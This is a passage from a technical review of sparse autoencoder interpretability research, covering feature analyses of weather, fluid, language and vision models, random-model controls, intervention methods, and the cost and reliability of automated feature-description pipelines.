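For tropical cyclones, the researchers could check the maps against labelled weather data from 2019 to 2021. The best feature, 3243, had an $F_1$ of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best neuron. Its three-year average map closely resembles the map of labelled cyclones, but it matches less well at individual points. If precision and recall were equal, about half of the points the feature identified would be outside the labelled areas.

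The results differed for two other phenomena. For atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air, the best neuron reached 0.30, close to the SAE features. For atmospheric blocking, a nearly stationary pressure pattern that disrupts the usual movement of weather, no feature exceeded 0.1. Blocking has labels and can be drawn on a map, so neither labels nor maps guarantee that a single feature will represent a phenomenon.

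### Changing a hurricane

MacMillan and Ouellette then tested whether feature 3243 affects forecasts. At each mesh point, they changed the activation vector $x$ to

$$x' = x + \gamma\, z_j\, d_j,$$

where $d_j$ is the feature's decoder direction and $\gamma$ sets the size of the change. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the feature's contribution grows by 10%. The rest of $x$ stays the same, so the SAE's reconstruction error can't affect the result, as it probably did in the Chronos ablations.

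They started a forecast as Hurricane Ida was rapidly strengthening on 28 August 2021 and ran it for 40 steps, or ten days, changing the feature at every step. They tried increases and decreases of 5%, 10% and 50%. A larger $\gamma$ consistently gave a stronger storm and a smaller one a weaker storm. The 50% increase produced a runaway, physically impossible storm. In the other runs, the hurricane kept roughly the same path and weakened over land. Other cyclones they tested responded similarly.

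The researchers also checked whether the modified storms obeyed the laws of physics. Around the eye of a hurricane, the pressure gradient should approximately balance the forces associated with the circling wind:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{v^2}{r} + f v.$$

Here $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, $Z$ is the height of a surface of equal pressure, $r$ is the distance from the eye, $v$ is the wind speed around it and $f$ measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. For intermediate changes, the wind and pressure still fitted this equation closely. This is good evidence that the feature affects the storm as a whole and not just one variable. However, MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge that GraphCast's later layers may have corrected an unrealistic change. Scaling an unrelated feature by the same amounts would help show how specific the effect is.

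### Is there one cyclone feature?

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, tested how much such results depend on the SAE. They trained five SAEs with different random seeds at each layer of GraphCast and compared the features with records of 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019. At layer 8, the typical $F_1$ of the best feature ranged from 0.345 to 0.512. The best feature led the next by 0.308 in one SAE but by only 0.027 in another, so one SAE may contain a clear "cyclone feature" while another, trained on the same activations, has two that match cyclones almost equally well.

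Top samples would also give a misleading picture of the best feature in their reference SAE, because they would probably show mainly mature storms. For Hurricane Dorian, the feature was weak and incomplete while the storm was developing, reached an $F_1$ of 0.846 near the storm's peak and weakened again before the end.

The choice of weather map also affects the comparison. From layer 8 onwards, the best features generally matched the cyclones' positions six hours later better than their current positions, which makes sense because GraphCast predicts the weather six hours ahead. Someone comparing a feature with the current map would therefore see it slightly displaced from the storm and might mistake this for an error.

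### Fluids that lose their shape

*Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization* (2026) points out that features in models of fluids have to describe continuous motion rather than separate concepts. In *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) studied Walrus, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 19 kinds of physical simulation. They chose a simple case, shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other and can curl into whorls. Their SAE had 22,528 features and took its input from the middle of the model's 40 blocks.

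To decide which maps to look at, they used enstrophy, a measure of how much the fluid is rotating:

$$\mathcal{E}(t) = \int \omega(x,t)^2\,dx,$$

where $\omega$ is the vorticity, or local rate of rotation. They added up each feature's activations over a 32 × 32 grid at every time-step and calculated the rank correlation between this total and enstrophy. The highest correlation was 0.85. When they shuffled the enstrophy values, 99% of correlations were below 0.30, but about 10% of the features exceeded that threshold. That is more than 2,000 features, so a high correlation with enstrophy does little to single out the important ones.

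The ranking has two further weaknesses. Enstrophy falls steadily in this kind of flow, so any feature that gradually fades will correlate with it. Shuffling the time-steps removes this trend, so the threshold is probably too low. Summing over the grid also discards location, so a feature can rank highly even if it is active in the wrong places.

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald mapped the top features in three simulations. They saw the clearest patterns in simulation 50, where feature 11253 covered one side of a channel and feature 1453 covered a large central area. In simulation 56, feature 1453 had a similar shape in the first snapshot but then disappeared. In simulation 3, even the top features formed no coherent pattern.

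Choosing the top ten features across all the simulations instead produced very similar maps for simulations 50 and 56 at time-step 15. For example, feature 8245 activated on the same kind of column in both. The similarity mostly disappeared by the later snapshots. Whorls that looked alike did not consistently activate the same features.

They call the physics murky because several explanations remain possible. Walrus may blur the flow, leaving less structure to detect, or spread its representation over many weakly active features. The problem could also lie in the SAE, the choice of layer or the ranking. Walrus's single-step predictions have no visible errors, but that accuracy doesn't show whether it uses familiar physical quantities internally. The large number of features also makes chance findings likely.

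### Perception, reference knowledge and stability

The difficulty in interpreting features can't simply be that the data is not made of images. MusicGen's features are easier to recognise than those of Walrus, although the Walrus features can be drawn. Being able to perceive a pattern helps a person to propose a description, but two other conditions affect whether the description holds up:

| Case | What a person can perceive | Reference knowledge | Stability |
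|---|---|---|---|
| MusicGen | Instruments, genres and textures | Music tags, with gaps | Some concepts recur across SAEs |
| HuBERT | Speech sounds, laughter, whispering | Transcripts and sound labels | 6–70% of features match across seeds |
| GraphCast cyclones | Storms on a map | Storm records | Present in all five SAEs, with varying accuracy |
| Walrus shear flow | Columns and whorls | Equations and enstrophy | Shapes often change between time-steps and simulations |

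Cyclones meet all three conditions fairly well. They have a visible shape, and weather agencies record where each one is. There is no comparable list of structures for Walrus. Its researchers know the equations that govern the fluid, but these don't divide the flow into named parts that a feature could match. A feature whose shape changes from one snapshot to the next is also hard to describe, even when each map is clear.

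These comparisons can't establish how much each condition matters, because the models, SAEs and methods of choosing features all differ. A more direct test would keep the features fixed and change only how people receive the samples. For example, one group could hear the top clips for a set of speech features while another saw them as plots of acoustic coefficients, like those in the JapaneseVowels study. Both groups would predict which new recordings activate each feature. If the listeners did better, the difference would come from perception.

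## Do coherent top samples show that a feature is real and that the model uses it?

Coherent top samples show that a feature's strongest activations have something in common. They don't show that the model learned to detect what those activations share, because a network with random weights can also contain a direction that responds to a single word. Researchers test for this by comparing features with those from untrained models or partly random SAEs. Coherent samples also don't show that the model's output depends on the feature, because a trained network can carry information that its later layers ignore. To test that, researchers change the feature and observe what happens to the output.

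### SAEs on untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on several versions of the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters:

- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before any training;
- the trained model with its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance, either including or excluding the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input);
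- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector every time a token appeared.

They sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model described each feature from its activating text, then used the description to judge which marked tokens activated it. For the largest Pythia model, the random versions' scores overlapped with the trained version's, while the control scored near chance. For the smallest model, the random versions scored relatively poorly. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear gap between trained and random versions of a one-layer model.

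The top samples suggest that a random network can score so well because its features can respond to single tokens. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature was active on "trainers" in samples about tennis coaches, medical training devices and sports shoes. In a version with random weights and embeddings, another was active on "Stark" in Starkville, in the company name Stark Raving Solutions and in Tony Stark. These lists are consistent, but the samples in each share only a token. A feature in the trained model was active on "Development" in three samples about economic development, so it could at least reflect something about the phrase.

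### How data alone produces coherent samples

A random network can preserve the structure of its input. Heap and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an input $x$ is a sum of a few directions plus noise:

$$x = Dz + \varepsilon.$$

The columns of $D$ are the directions, and $z$ is a list of amounts that are mostly zero. If a layer multiplies $x$ by a random matrix $W$, the result is

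$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon.$$

The sparse $z$ is unchanged, but the directions are now the columns of $WD$. An SAE trained on $Wx$ can learn those columns, and its features will be active on the same inputs as before. In a language model, $z$ could record which token is present. The SAE can then have a feature for "trainers" as long as that token always enters the network as the same vector and the network doesn't erase the difference between tokens. The control removes the first condition, which fits its near-chance scores.

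Real networks also contain non-linear steps. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data and word vectors through small random networks and found that the outputs were still easy to represent sparsely, sometimes easier than the inputs. Random networks may therefore create some sparse structure as well as preserve it. The experiments don't establish which effect matters more in Pythia.

The problem isn't limited to text, as the seasonal features of the randomly weighted GraphCast and the amino-acid features of the shuffled ESM-2 showed.

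### SAEs with random parts

An SAE can also produce interpretable features when much of its structure is random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 features on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three restricted versions. The first froze the decoder directions at their random starting values, and the second froze the encoder directions at theirs. The third, which they call soft-frozen, let each decoder direction move during training but kept its cosine similarity with its starting value at 0.8 or higher.

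For one type of SAE, features from the soft-frozen version had an average interpretability score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained version. Across the main comparisons, the baselines scored 0.69 at identifying concepts from single features, compared with 0.72 for the fully trained SAEs. On causal editing, which tests whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject without altering others, the baselines scored 0.73 and the fully trained SAEs scored 0.72.

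However, training can still change the soft-frozen version substantially. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular concept, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02. Because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, training could raise this to about 0.6 while keeping a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the starting direction. The encoder, which determines when each feature is active, could learn without restriction. Good top samples from this version are therefore partly a product of learning.

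Freezing the encoder is a more direct test of top samples, because it fixes the direction each feature responds to and lets training change only the threshold. Freezing lowered the scores considerably, though about 30% of the features still scored above 0.7. It also reduced the share of variance that one type of SAE explained from 0.85 to 0.60. So training improves a dictionary, but some features look interpretable even when their directions are untrained, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found with random directions in BERT. Gemma itself was trained in all these tests, so even a random direction could respond to something the model had learned.

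Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. Each sample combined about 20 of 3,200 features, each a direction in a 100-dimensional space. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7% to 9% of them while explaining 71% of the variance. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. The fourth type, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%, and it recovered 99.9% when all features were equally common. The artificial features occurred independently, unlike concepts in text, so these percentages can't be applied to language models. But the experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well using features that don't match the true ones.

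### Measures that separate trained from untrained models

Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random models by measuring the entropy of each feature's activation across the different tokens in its top samples. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, while in random models it was usually lower and features did not become more complex with depth. Only the trained model had features that were active on many different tokens and also had high interpretability scores. Heap and colleagues therefore don't claim that SAEs find only token features in trained models. A feature for a topic expressed in many words could meet both criteria, unlike a feature for "trainers".

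*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examines the computation between features instead of the features alone. The Jacobian is a table showing how much each feature in a layer's output changes when each feature in its input changes slightly. It was sparser in trained models than in random ones, so each output feature depended on fewer input features. The difference was modest with ordinary SAEs and larger with SAEs trained to make the table sparse.

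*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) also ran a control on untrained models and found almost no features, but it searched small groups of a model's own dimensions instead of using SAEs. None of 175 candidates reached the threshold in random versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, while 11 did in Mistral 7B. A separate search without labels found one feature in 600 attempts, and it was active on unrelated tokens such as "widely", "itched" and "EqualTo". These results suggest that the outcome of an untrained-model control depends on how features are found. They don't contradict Heap and colleagues, whose SAEs could learn new directions for each random model.

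Expert labels can also distinguish trained models from random ones if they describe more than the input's basic units, as Swiss-Prot's labels did for ESM-2. Similarly, researchers found much more meaningful structure in trained board-game models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because a useful concept in chess, such as a knight fork, need not be a sparse property of the input.

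Retraining the SAE with another seed tests whether a feature depends on an accident of training. In the GPT-2 experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Stable features had better automated interpretability scores, and GPT-5 could distinguish them from unstable ones with 88% accuracy from their descriptions alone. But a feature can recur because the data keeps producing it, so retraining the SAE can't replace a comparison with an untrained model.

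A larger dictionary can also improve interpretability scores without improving the SAE in other ways. *SAEBench* (2025), which compares SAEs on several tasks, found that as dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 features, these scores generally rose but most types of SAE became worse at isolating concepts.

### Important features that change with the seed

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the features with the largest effect on several language models were less reproducible than features chosen at random. They set each feature to zero and ranked features by how much this worsened next-token predictions. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 features had no close match in an SAE trained with another seed. In GPT-2 and four other affected models, 50 features chosen at random would have included an average of 19 to 27 without a match,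 depending on the model.

The cause is a few extremely large values, called massive activations, that some language models produce at certain tokens. In middle layers, they can put 70% to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component. An SAE has to reproduce this direction to reach a low loss, but a TopK SAE can do so in many ways.

For example, let $v$ be the dominant direction and $u$ a direction perpendicular to it, both of length one. Suppose two features have the decoder directions

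$$d_1 = 0.5\,v + 0.87\,u, \qquad d_2 = 0.5\,v - 0.87\,u.$$

If both have an activation of 100, their contributions add up to $100v$ and the $u$ parts cancel. Another training run could produce the same sum with a different perpendicular direction. If we remove the first feature, the SAE produces $50v - 87u$, which has only half of the $v$ part and a large amount of $u$. The ablation may do great damage even though the model never used $u$ to represent anything at that position.

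This matches what Delisle and Tan measured. In four models, removing only the part of a top feature that was perpendicular to the dominant direction caused 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole feature. Such features were about 1% of those in use, but they filled the top of the ranking. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features had little effect on GPT-2's predictions. They removed random samples of features instead of those with the largest effects, so their finding may still be true of most unstable features.

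The example also suggests a remedy, an L1 penalty, which would favour a single feature aligned with $v$ because it would need an activation of only 100, while the pair needs a total of 200. When Delisle and Tan added a small penalty to their GPT-2 SAEs, the share of top-50 features that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards gave a similar improvement.

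For an existing SAE, it is enough to exclude from the ranking features partly aligned with the dominant direction. Between 77.5% and 96% of the new top 50 then recurred. In GPT-2, their average ablation effect was 0.013, compared with 0.097 for the original top 50, so most of the apparent importance had come from the features that rebuild the dominant direction. The new ranking was also more useful for changing a model's behaviour. In Pythia-1.4B, changing five of the top 50 features switched the model's choice between "is" and "are" in 31.9% of cases with the new ranking and in none with the old one.

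The dominant direction also distorts reconstruction scores. One SAE for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. The problem does not affect every SAE. In two Gemma 2 models, 87% and 92% of the top features recurred without any correction, and ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had high recurrence rates in all eight models tested. Researchers can check whether the problem affects a layer by measuring the share of variance along the first principal component.

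### Association is not use

Top samples show which inputs coincide with high activations. Suppose a feature's samples all show the wings of blue jays. The feature could respond to blue, to feathers or to the whole bird, and the classifier might not use the feature for any of these.

Formal statistics can reduce chance findings without answering the question about use. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, looked for features related to sentiment in 4,096 sentences from film reviews. With 32,768 features in the SAE, many could correlate with positive or negative reviews by luck. Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation and gave each a "knockoff", an artificial variable with the same correlations to the other features but no additional information about sentiment. A model then predicted sentiment from all 1,024 variables. The statistic for feature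 $j$ is

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|,$$

where $\beta_j$ and $\tilde{\beta}_j$ are the weights that the model gives to the feature and its knockoff. For a feature unrelated to sentiment, $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative values therefore gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. Using this estimate, Enkhbayar set a threshold intended to keep false discoveries to 10%, and 129 features passed.

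Enkhbayar describes the remaining 75% as noise or spurious correlations, but the test covers only sentiment, so even a real feature for commas would fail. An untrained model's feature for the word "terrible" could pass, because the word itself is associated with bad reviews. The guarantee also depends on how well the knockoffs imitate the features. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, which only roughly approximates values that are often zero.

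### Controlled edits, ablation and steering

A researcher can test an interpretation of the blue-jay samples by changing either the input or the feature. Recolouring the wing without changing its shape tests whether blue activates the feature. Claye and colleagues used this kind of edit when they replaced one gene at a time in a cell. Such edits test the link from concept to feature. Ablation and steering change the feature inside the model, so they test the link from feature to output. A claim that the model recognises blue jays by their colour needs evidence for both links.

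*Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test whether the model uses a feature. They encode the activation vector with the SAE, change the chosen feature, decode the result and add back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Adding back this error avoids the problem that probably affected the Chronos ablations.

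In one example, a bird classifier using activations from the image model CLIP identified a picture as a blue jay. The samples for a strongly active feature suggested blue feathers. When Stevens and colleagues suppressed that feature, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. In another example, they suppressed a "sand" feature in the image model DINOv2 across a whole scene. The areas labelled as sand were relabelled "earth, ground" or "water", while the labels in the rest of the scene changed little.

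The same work shows that top samples can refute a hypothesis as well as suggest one. A CLIP feature was active on several Brazilian images, including the flag and the pavement at Copacabana, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. The closest DINOv2 feature was also active on the Brazilian images, but its top samples from a large image collection were lamps. Stevens and colleagues concluded that the DINOv2 feature wasn't a reliable feature for Brazil. Most of their evidence is selected examples that readers can explore with interactive tools, so we can't tell how often suppressing a feature changes the output in the way its top samples suggest.

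An intervention also needs a comparison, such as setting an unrelated feature to zero or adding a random direction of the same size, to show how much change any disturbance would cause. This matters because the soft-frozen SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues did as well on causal editing as the fully trained ones. That test changes a chosen set of features, and a large enough set of partly random directions can combine to produce the required edit. A successful edit can therefore show that the combined change affects the output without showing that each feature represents a separate part of the model's computation.

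Results can depend on the value that replaces the original activation, and zero may be unusual for a feature that is nearly always active. Delisle and Tan also tried replacing a feature's activation with values sampled at random from that feature's activations across the data. In GPT-2, 4% of the top-ranked features recurred across seeds when they did this at every token, compared with 83% when they replaced only non-zero activations. The two procedures also ranked quite different features as important.

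A failed intervention is also ambiguous, because other features may carry the same information, as they seem to in the aircraft classifier and in Whisper and HuBERT. A large change can produce a misleading effect by pushing the model into a state it never reaches on real inputs, so testing several small changes is more informative than testing one extreme value.

### Turning an intervention into an image

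A changed prediction shows that a feature matters but may not show which property it represents. *From Activation to Intervention* therefore turns the changed activations back into a picture. The method amplifies or weakens a feature's contribution to the activation vectors, as MacMillan and Ouellette did in GraphCast, but only at the image patches that account for most of the feature's activation. A separate network, already trained to reconstruct images from such vectors, then produces the picture.

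The top images for one feature showed birds with pale tails, but the feature could also have represented the tail's position or a bird in flight. Amplifying the feature made the tail whiter, so a person can compare two versions of the same bird instead of guessing what different birds have in common.

To test the explanations, the researchers randomly selected 1,000 features from those that passed filters for density and for activity on backgrounds. They gave GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, different kinds of evidence about each feature and asked it to predict which of two similar images activated the feature more strongly. Random guessing would be right half the time. They tested all eight combinations of two image models and four datasets. The "bottom" images below have low activations.

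| Evidence | Average of the eight | NABirds, DINOv3 | ImageNet, DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 63.6% | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Top images | 66.8% | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| Top images and interventions | 67.5% | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| Top and bottom images | 71.7% | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| Top images, bottom images and interventions | 72.7% | 74.8% | 76.2% |

Adding bottom images, on which the feature is inactive, improved average accuracy by five points. Adding interventions improved it by only one more point, although accuracy rose in seven of the eight combinations. Inactive examples are therefore a good first addition when interpreting image features, since they need no extra model. The test may undervalue interventions, because it involves predicting when a feature is active, while an intervention shows what the feature does. Even with all the evidence, more than a quarter of the predictions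 were wrong.

The pictures also depend on the network that generates them. When the researchers fed the edited images back into the original model, the chosen patch feature changed in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. Features that describe a whole image, which the researchers changed through a combination of patch features, did so 87.0% of the time. A visible change may therefore include details that the generating network added from its own training, so it helps to check the feature's new activation.

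### What series and gene data would need

The same method would require a decoder that turns a model's internal vectors back into a time series or a list of gene activities. The decoder would have to reconstruct unmodified samples accurately, so that a change in the output came from the feature and not from the decoder. The researcher would also need to feed the new sample back into the original model, as with the images.

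Some models already have a decoder or something close to one. GraphCast produces a weather forecast, so MacMillan and Ouellette could amplify a cyclone feature and look at the resulting storm. The gene model scVI includes a decoder. A classifier such as the one for Japanese vowels has none, and its 270 training recordings would probably be too few to train a good one. If a model normalises each window before processing it, a decoder could recover the shape of a series but not its original level or scale.

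People would still have to interpret the result. Most can see that a tail has become whiter, but they would need to compare a change in 300 genes with known pathways, and they might need an engineer to interpret a changed sensor trace. The main benefit would be that the two samples differ only in the effects of one intervention, whereas two real cells or machines can differ in many ways.

### Reading a feature from the weights

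It is also possible to ask what a feature does without collecting any samples. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compare an SAE's weights with those of the language model around it. For feature $j$ and token $t$, they compute two scores:

$$\text{in}_j(t) = w_j \cdot e_t, \qquad \text{out}_j(t) = \mathrm{Norm}(d_j) \cdot u_t.$$

Here $w_j$ is the feature's encoder direction and $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$, so a high first score means that the token tends to activate the feature. In the second score, $d_j$ is the feature's decoder direction, Norm is the model's final normalisation step, and $u_t$ is the vector the model uses to score $t$ as the next token. A high value means that the feature directly promotes $t$. For one feature in Gemma 2 9B, the highest-scoring output tokens include "freezer", "refrigeration" and "ice".

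Liu and Deng count a feature as describable in this way if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and embeddings and its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. With output scores, an average of 24% of features passed in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from nearly zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last. With input scores, Llama had many describable features in early layers and almost none after the first third of the model.

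These shares depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng chose. For the output scores, they set each threshold at the median of a layer two thirds of the way through the model, so half of that layer's features pass each criterion by construction. "About a quarter" is therefore not an independent estimate of how many features have a clear role. The pattern across layers is more reliable because it changed little when they varied the thresholds.

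They also checked the output scores by ablation. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, removing a describable feature changed the score of its associated token more than removing a comparison feature did. This is good evidence that the calculation predicts a real effect, but they tested each feature only on the prompt that activated it most strongly, so the result doesn't show what weak activations do.

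A feature that fails the criteria may still affect the output indirectly. Liu and Deng found that the decoder directions of some of these features influence which earlier tokens the next layer's attention draws information from. Removing these features changed the attention far more than removing comparison features. A list of promoted tokens would not show this role, and a list of top samples might not either. The weights can also show what a feature does when samples don't, as with the dense feature that promotes tokens beginning with R.

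The token scores are most informative when individual tokens have meaning. For a protein model, they would rank only 20 amino acids, so they could identify a glycine feature but not a binding-site feature. For Chronos, whose tokens are ranges of values, they might show that a feature promotes high values but would not distinguish a trend from a seasonal peak.

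## Can the method keep up with tens of thousands of features?

The SAEs that Mishra trained on Chronos have 49,152 features between them. Reading the top samples of every feature, at three minutes per feature, would take one researcher about 2,460 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Having a second reader check the first would double that. Better tools help, but not enough. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *DECODE* that three researchers using a purpose-built program needed between half a minute and 1.1 minutes per judgement. At that speed, 49,152 features would still take 400 to 900 hours.

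### Why studies show a few chosen features

Kim and colleagues note that manual studies typically cover around a hundred features. A random sample of that size is enough to estimate the share of interpretable features to within about ten percentage points, however large the dictionary is.

Researchers rarely choose the examples in a paper at random. Suppose one researcher reads 100 features, finds 40 clear ones and prints the best eight. Another reads 100 features of a worse SAE, finds only eight clear ones and prints them all. Both papers show eight clear features, and a reader can't tell from them which SAE is better. The selection also skews readers' idea of a typical feature, because features with mixed or faint patterns seldom appear in print. Researchers can avoid this by stating how many features they read, or by adding a random sample to the chosen examples.

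### Automated interpretation, step by step

Automated interpretation replaces the human reader with a language model. The research group EleutherAI published an open-source pipeline for SAE features in July 2024, and Paulo and colleagues describe its later form. It has four steps:

1. **Collect.** The program runs the model over 10 million tokens of text and records where each feature is active.
2. **Sample.** For each feature it picks 40 snippets of 32 tokens. They can be the strongest ones, a random selection of all active ones, or equal numbers from each tenth of the activation ranking.
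3. **Describe.** A language model, the explainer, receives the snippets with the active tokens marked and their activations listed. The prompt asks for a short description of what they have in common.
4. **Score.** A language model, the scorer, receives the description and a new set of snippets, and has to work out which of them activate the feature.

Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B as the explainer. They told it in the prompt that it could leave out uninformative examples and should not list several possible interpretations. This keeps descriptions short, but pushes the explainer towards a single answer when a feature has two unrelated meanings. They acknowledge that features that depend on more than 32 tokens of text are also likely to get poor descriptions.

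The simplest score is detection. The scorer sees five snippets at a time and answers 1 or 0 for each. In the main tests, each feature had 100 snippets that activated it, ten from each tenth of the ranking, and 100 that did not. Here is an invented result:

| | Scorer answers "active" | Scorer answers "inactive" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 active snippets | 70 | 30 |
| 100 inactive snippets | 12 | 88 |

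The score is the share of correct answers, (70 + 88) / 200 = 0.79. If 45 of the 70 came from the stronger half of the activations and 25 from the weaker half, the description would fit strong activations much better than weak ones. Guessing would score about 0.5. For an SAE with 131,000 features on Gemma 2 9B, the median score was 0.74, and it fell to 0.51 when descriptions were assigned at random.

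A good score on a balanced test is a poor guide to performance in searches of ordinary data, as with the detectors of viral DNA. If one snippet in 1,000 activates the feature, the error rates in the table would produce about 170 false detections for every correct one.

Another test is fuzzing, in which the scorer sees snippets with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places. In simulation, an older method, the scorer predicts the activation at every token. An embedding test uses no scorer. It checks whether a small text model's embedding of the description is closer to the embeddings of active snippets than to those of inactive ones.

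The same description can score well on one test and poorly on another. One feature, mostly active on "is" and similar words, was described as "verbs that link a subject to additional information". The description scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The scorer recognised the right words when they were marked, but couldn't tell from the description which sentences would activate the feature. The description of another feature, for web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, because simulation requires predicting where in the address the feature is active.

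### What it costs

Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing descriptions for a million features costs $200 with their setup. Testing costs much more. With 100 snippets per feature, the prices for 100,000 features are:

| Test | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 | $219,100 |

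Money is not much of an obstacle. The embedding test costs about $50. At the Llama prices, describing 49,152 features would cost about $10, and a detection test with 200 snippets per feature would cost about $580.

How well the descriptions are written isn't the main obstacle either. For 100 features, descriptions by a person and by Llama both had a median detection score of 0.74, and Claude's had 0.75. All three worked from similar evidence, so it makes sense to look at how the pipeline chooses that evidence.

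### How the sampling changes the description

Descriptions based on only the strongest samples tend to be narrow. When the explainer received only the top samples for one feature, it described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. When it received samples from across the activation range, it added "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. The feature seems to respond partly to spelling, like the coffee feature that was active on "coffin", and only the wider sample revealed this.

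For another feature, the wider sample led to a worse explanation. From the top samples, the explainer wrote that the feature concerns food and eating, and this explanation scored 0.89 on detection. From the wider sample, it wrote a vague explanation about prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, which scored 0.54.

Such large changes mostly average out. The median detection score was 0.72 with top samples and 0.74 with either kind of wider sampling. Wider samples had a slightly larger advantage on fuzzing, while top samples did better on the embedding test. The test design also favours wider sampling, because the active test snippets come from across the range too. Generating a description from each kind of sample and keeping the one that scores better on new snippets would be reasonable.

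### Descriptions that pass an easy test

Choosing inactive snippets at random makes the detection test too easy. EleutherAI's example is a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, but the test can reveal this only if the inactive snippets include "stop" in other contexts. If one snippet in 1,000 includes it, a random sample of 100 will contain no such snippet about 90% of the time.

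Generating new text from the description is a stricter test. EleutherAI found that many descriptions failed to produce text that activated the feature. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Gemma 2 9B. Neuronpedia described a feature as coding syntax related to web development or programming instructions, but a sentence about an HTML template, written to fit that description, had an activation of zero. The paper's own system described the feature as references to the core library of the Dart programming language, and a sentence based on that description reached 135.5. The highest activation previously listed for a sample from the dataset was 80.6.

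SAEExplainer uses such results for training. It writes several candidate descriptions of a feature, another language model writes texts for each, and the texts are run through the real model to measure the feature's activations. The explainer is then trained to prefer the candidate with the highest activation over one that sounds plausible but activates the feature less. On two layers of Gemma 2 9B, its descriptions scored 46% and 55% on a test of whether generated texts activate the feature, compared with 21% and 28% for Neuronpedia's default descriptions. GPT-5 reached 39% and 49% without this training. The reward is the highest activation among a candidate's texts, so it encourages descriptions of what activates a feature most, but gives no incentive to cover weak activations.

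### How much of a score comes from the pipeline

People use these scores to compare SAEs, so it matters whether a score would stay the same if someone repeated the test. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, changed one part of the pipeline at a time. They used about 250 features from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They tried four text collections, five random draws of ten samples from a feature's top 100, two explainers, three rewordings of each description and three types of SAE. The table shows how much of the variance they attribute to each choice:

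| Source of variance | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 60% | 46% | 38% | 39% |
| Draw of samples | 20% | 17% | 50% | 47% |
| Explainer | 11% | 9% | 5% | 5% |
| Wording | 8% | 13% | 4% | 5% |
| Type of SAE | 1% | 15% | 2% | 3% |

These figures come from their detailed breakdown. Their main text gives slightly different ones, such as 11% instead of 15% for the type of SAE. Each column adds up to about 100%, so the percentages compare these five sources with one another and leave out differences between features.

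The type of SAE contributes little to the variance in scores, so a small difference in score between SAEs in different papers may only reflect different texts or samples. Some of the variance from the text collection may be legitimate, because a feature for legal language will behave differently on computer code. But scores also disagreed between two collections of general web text, where this explanation is less convincing.

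To measure reliability, van der Ben and colleagues used the intraclass correlation,

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

where the first variance is between features and the second is between repeated scores of the same feature. A value of 1 means that every feature gets the same score each time. For detection on Pythia, the ICC was 0.82 when only the wording changed and 0.75 when the explainer changed, but 0.18 when the samples changed.

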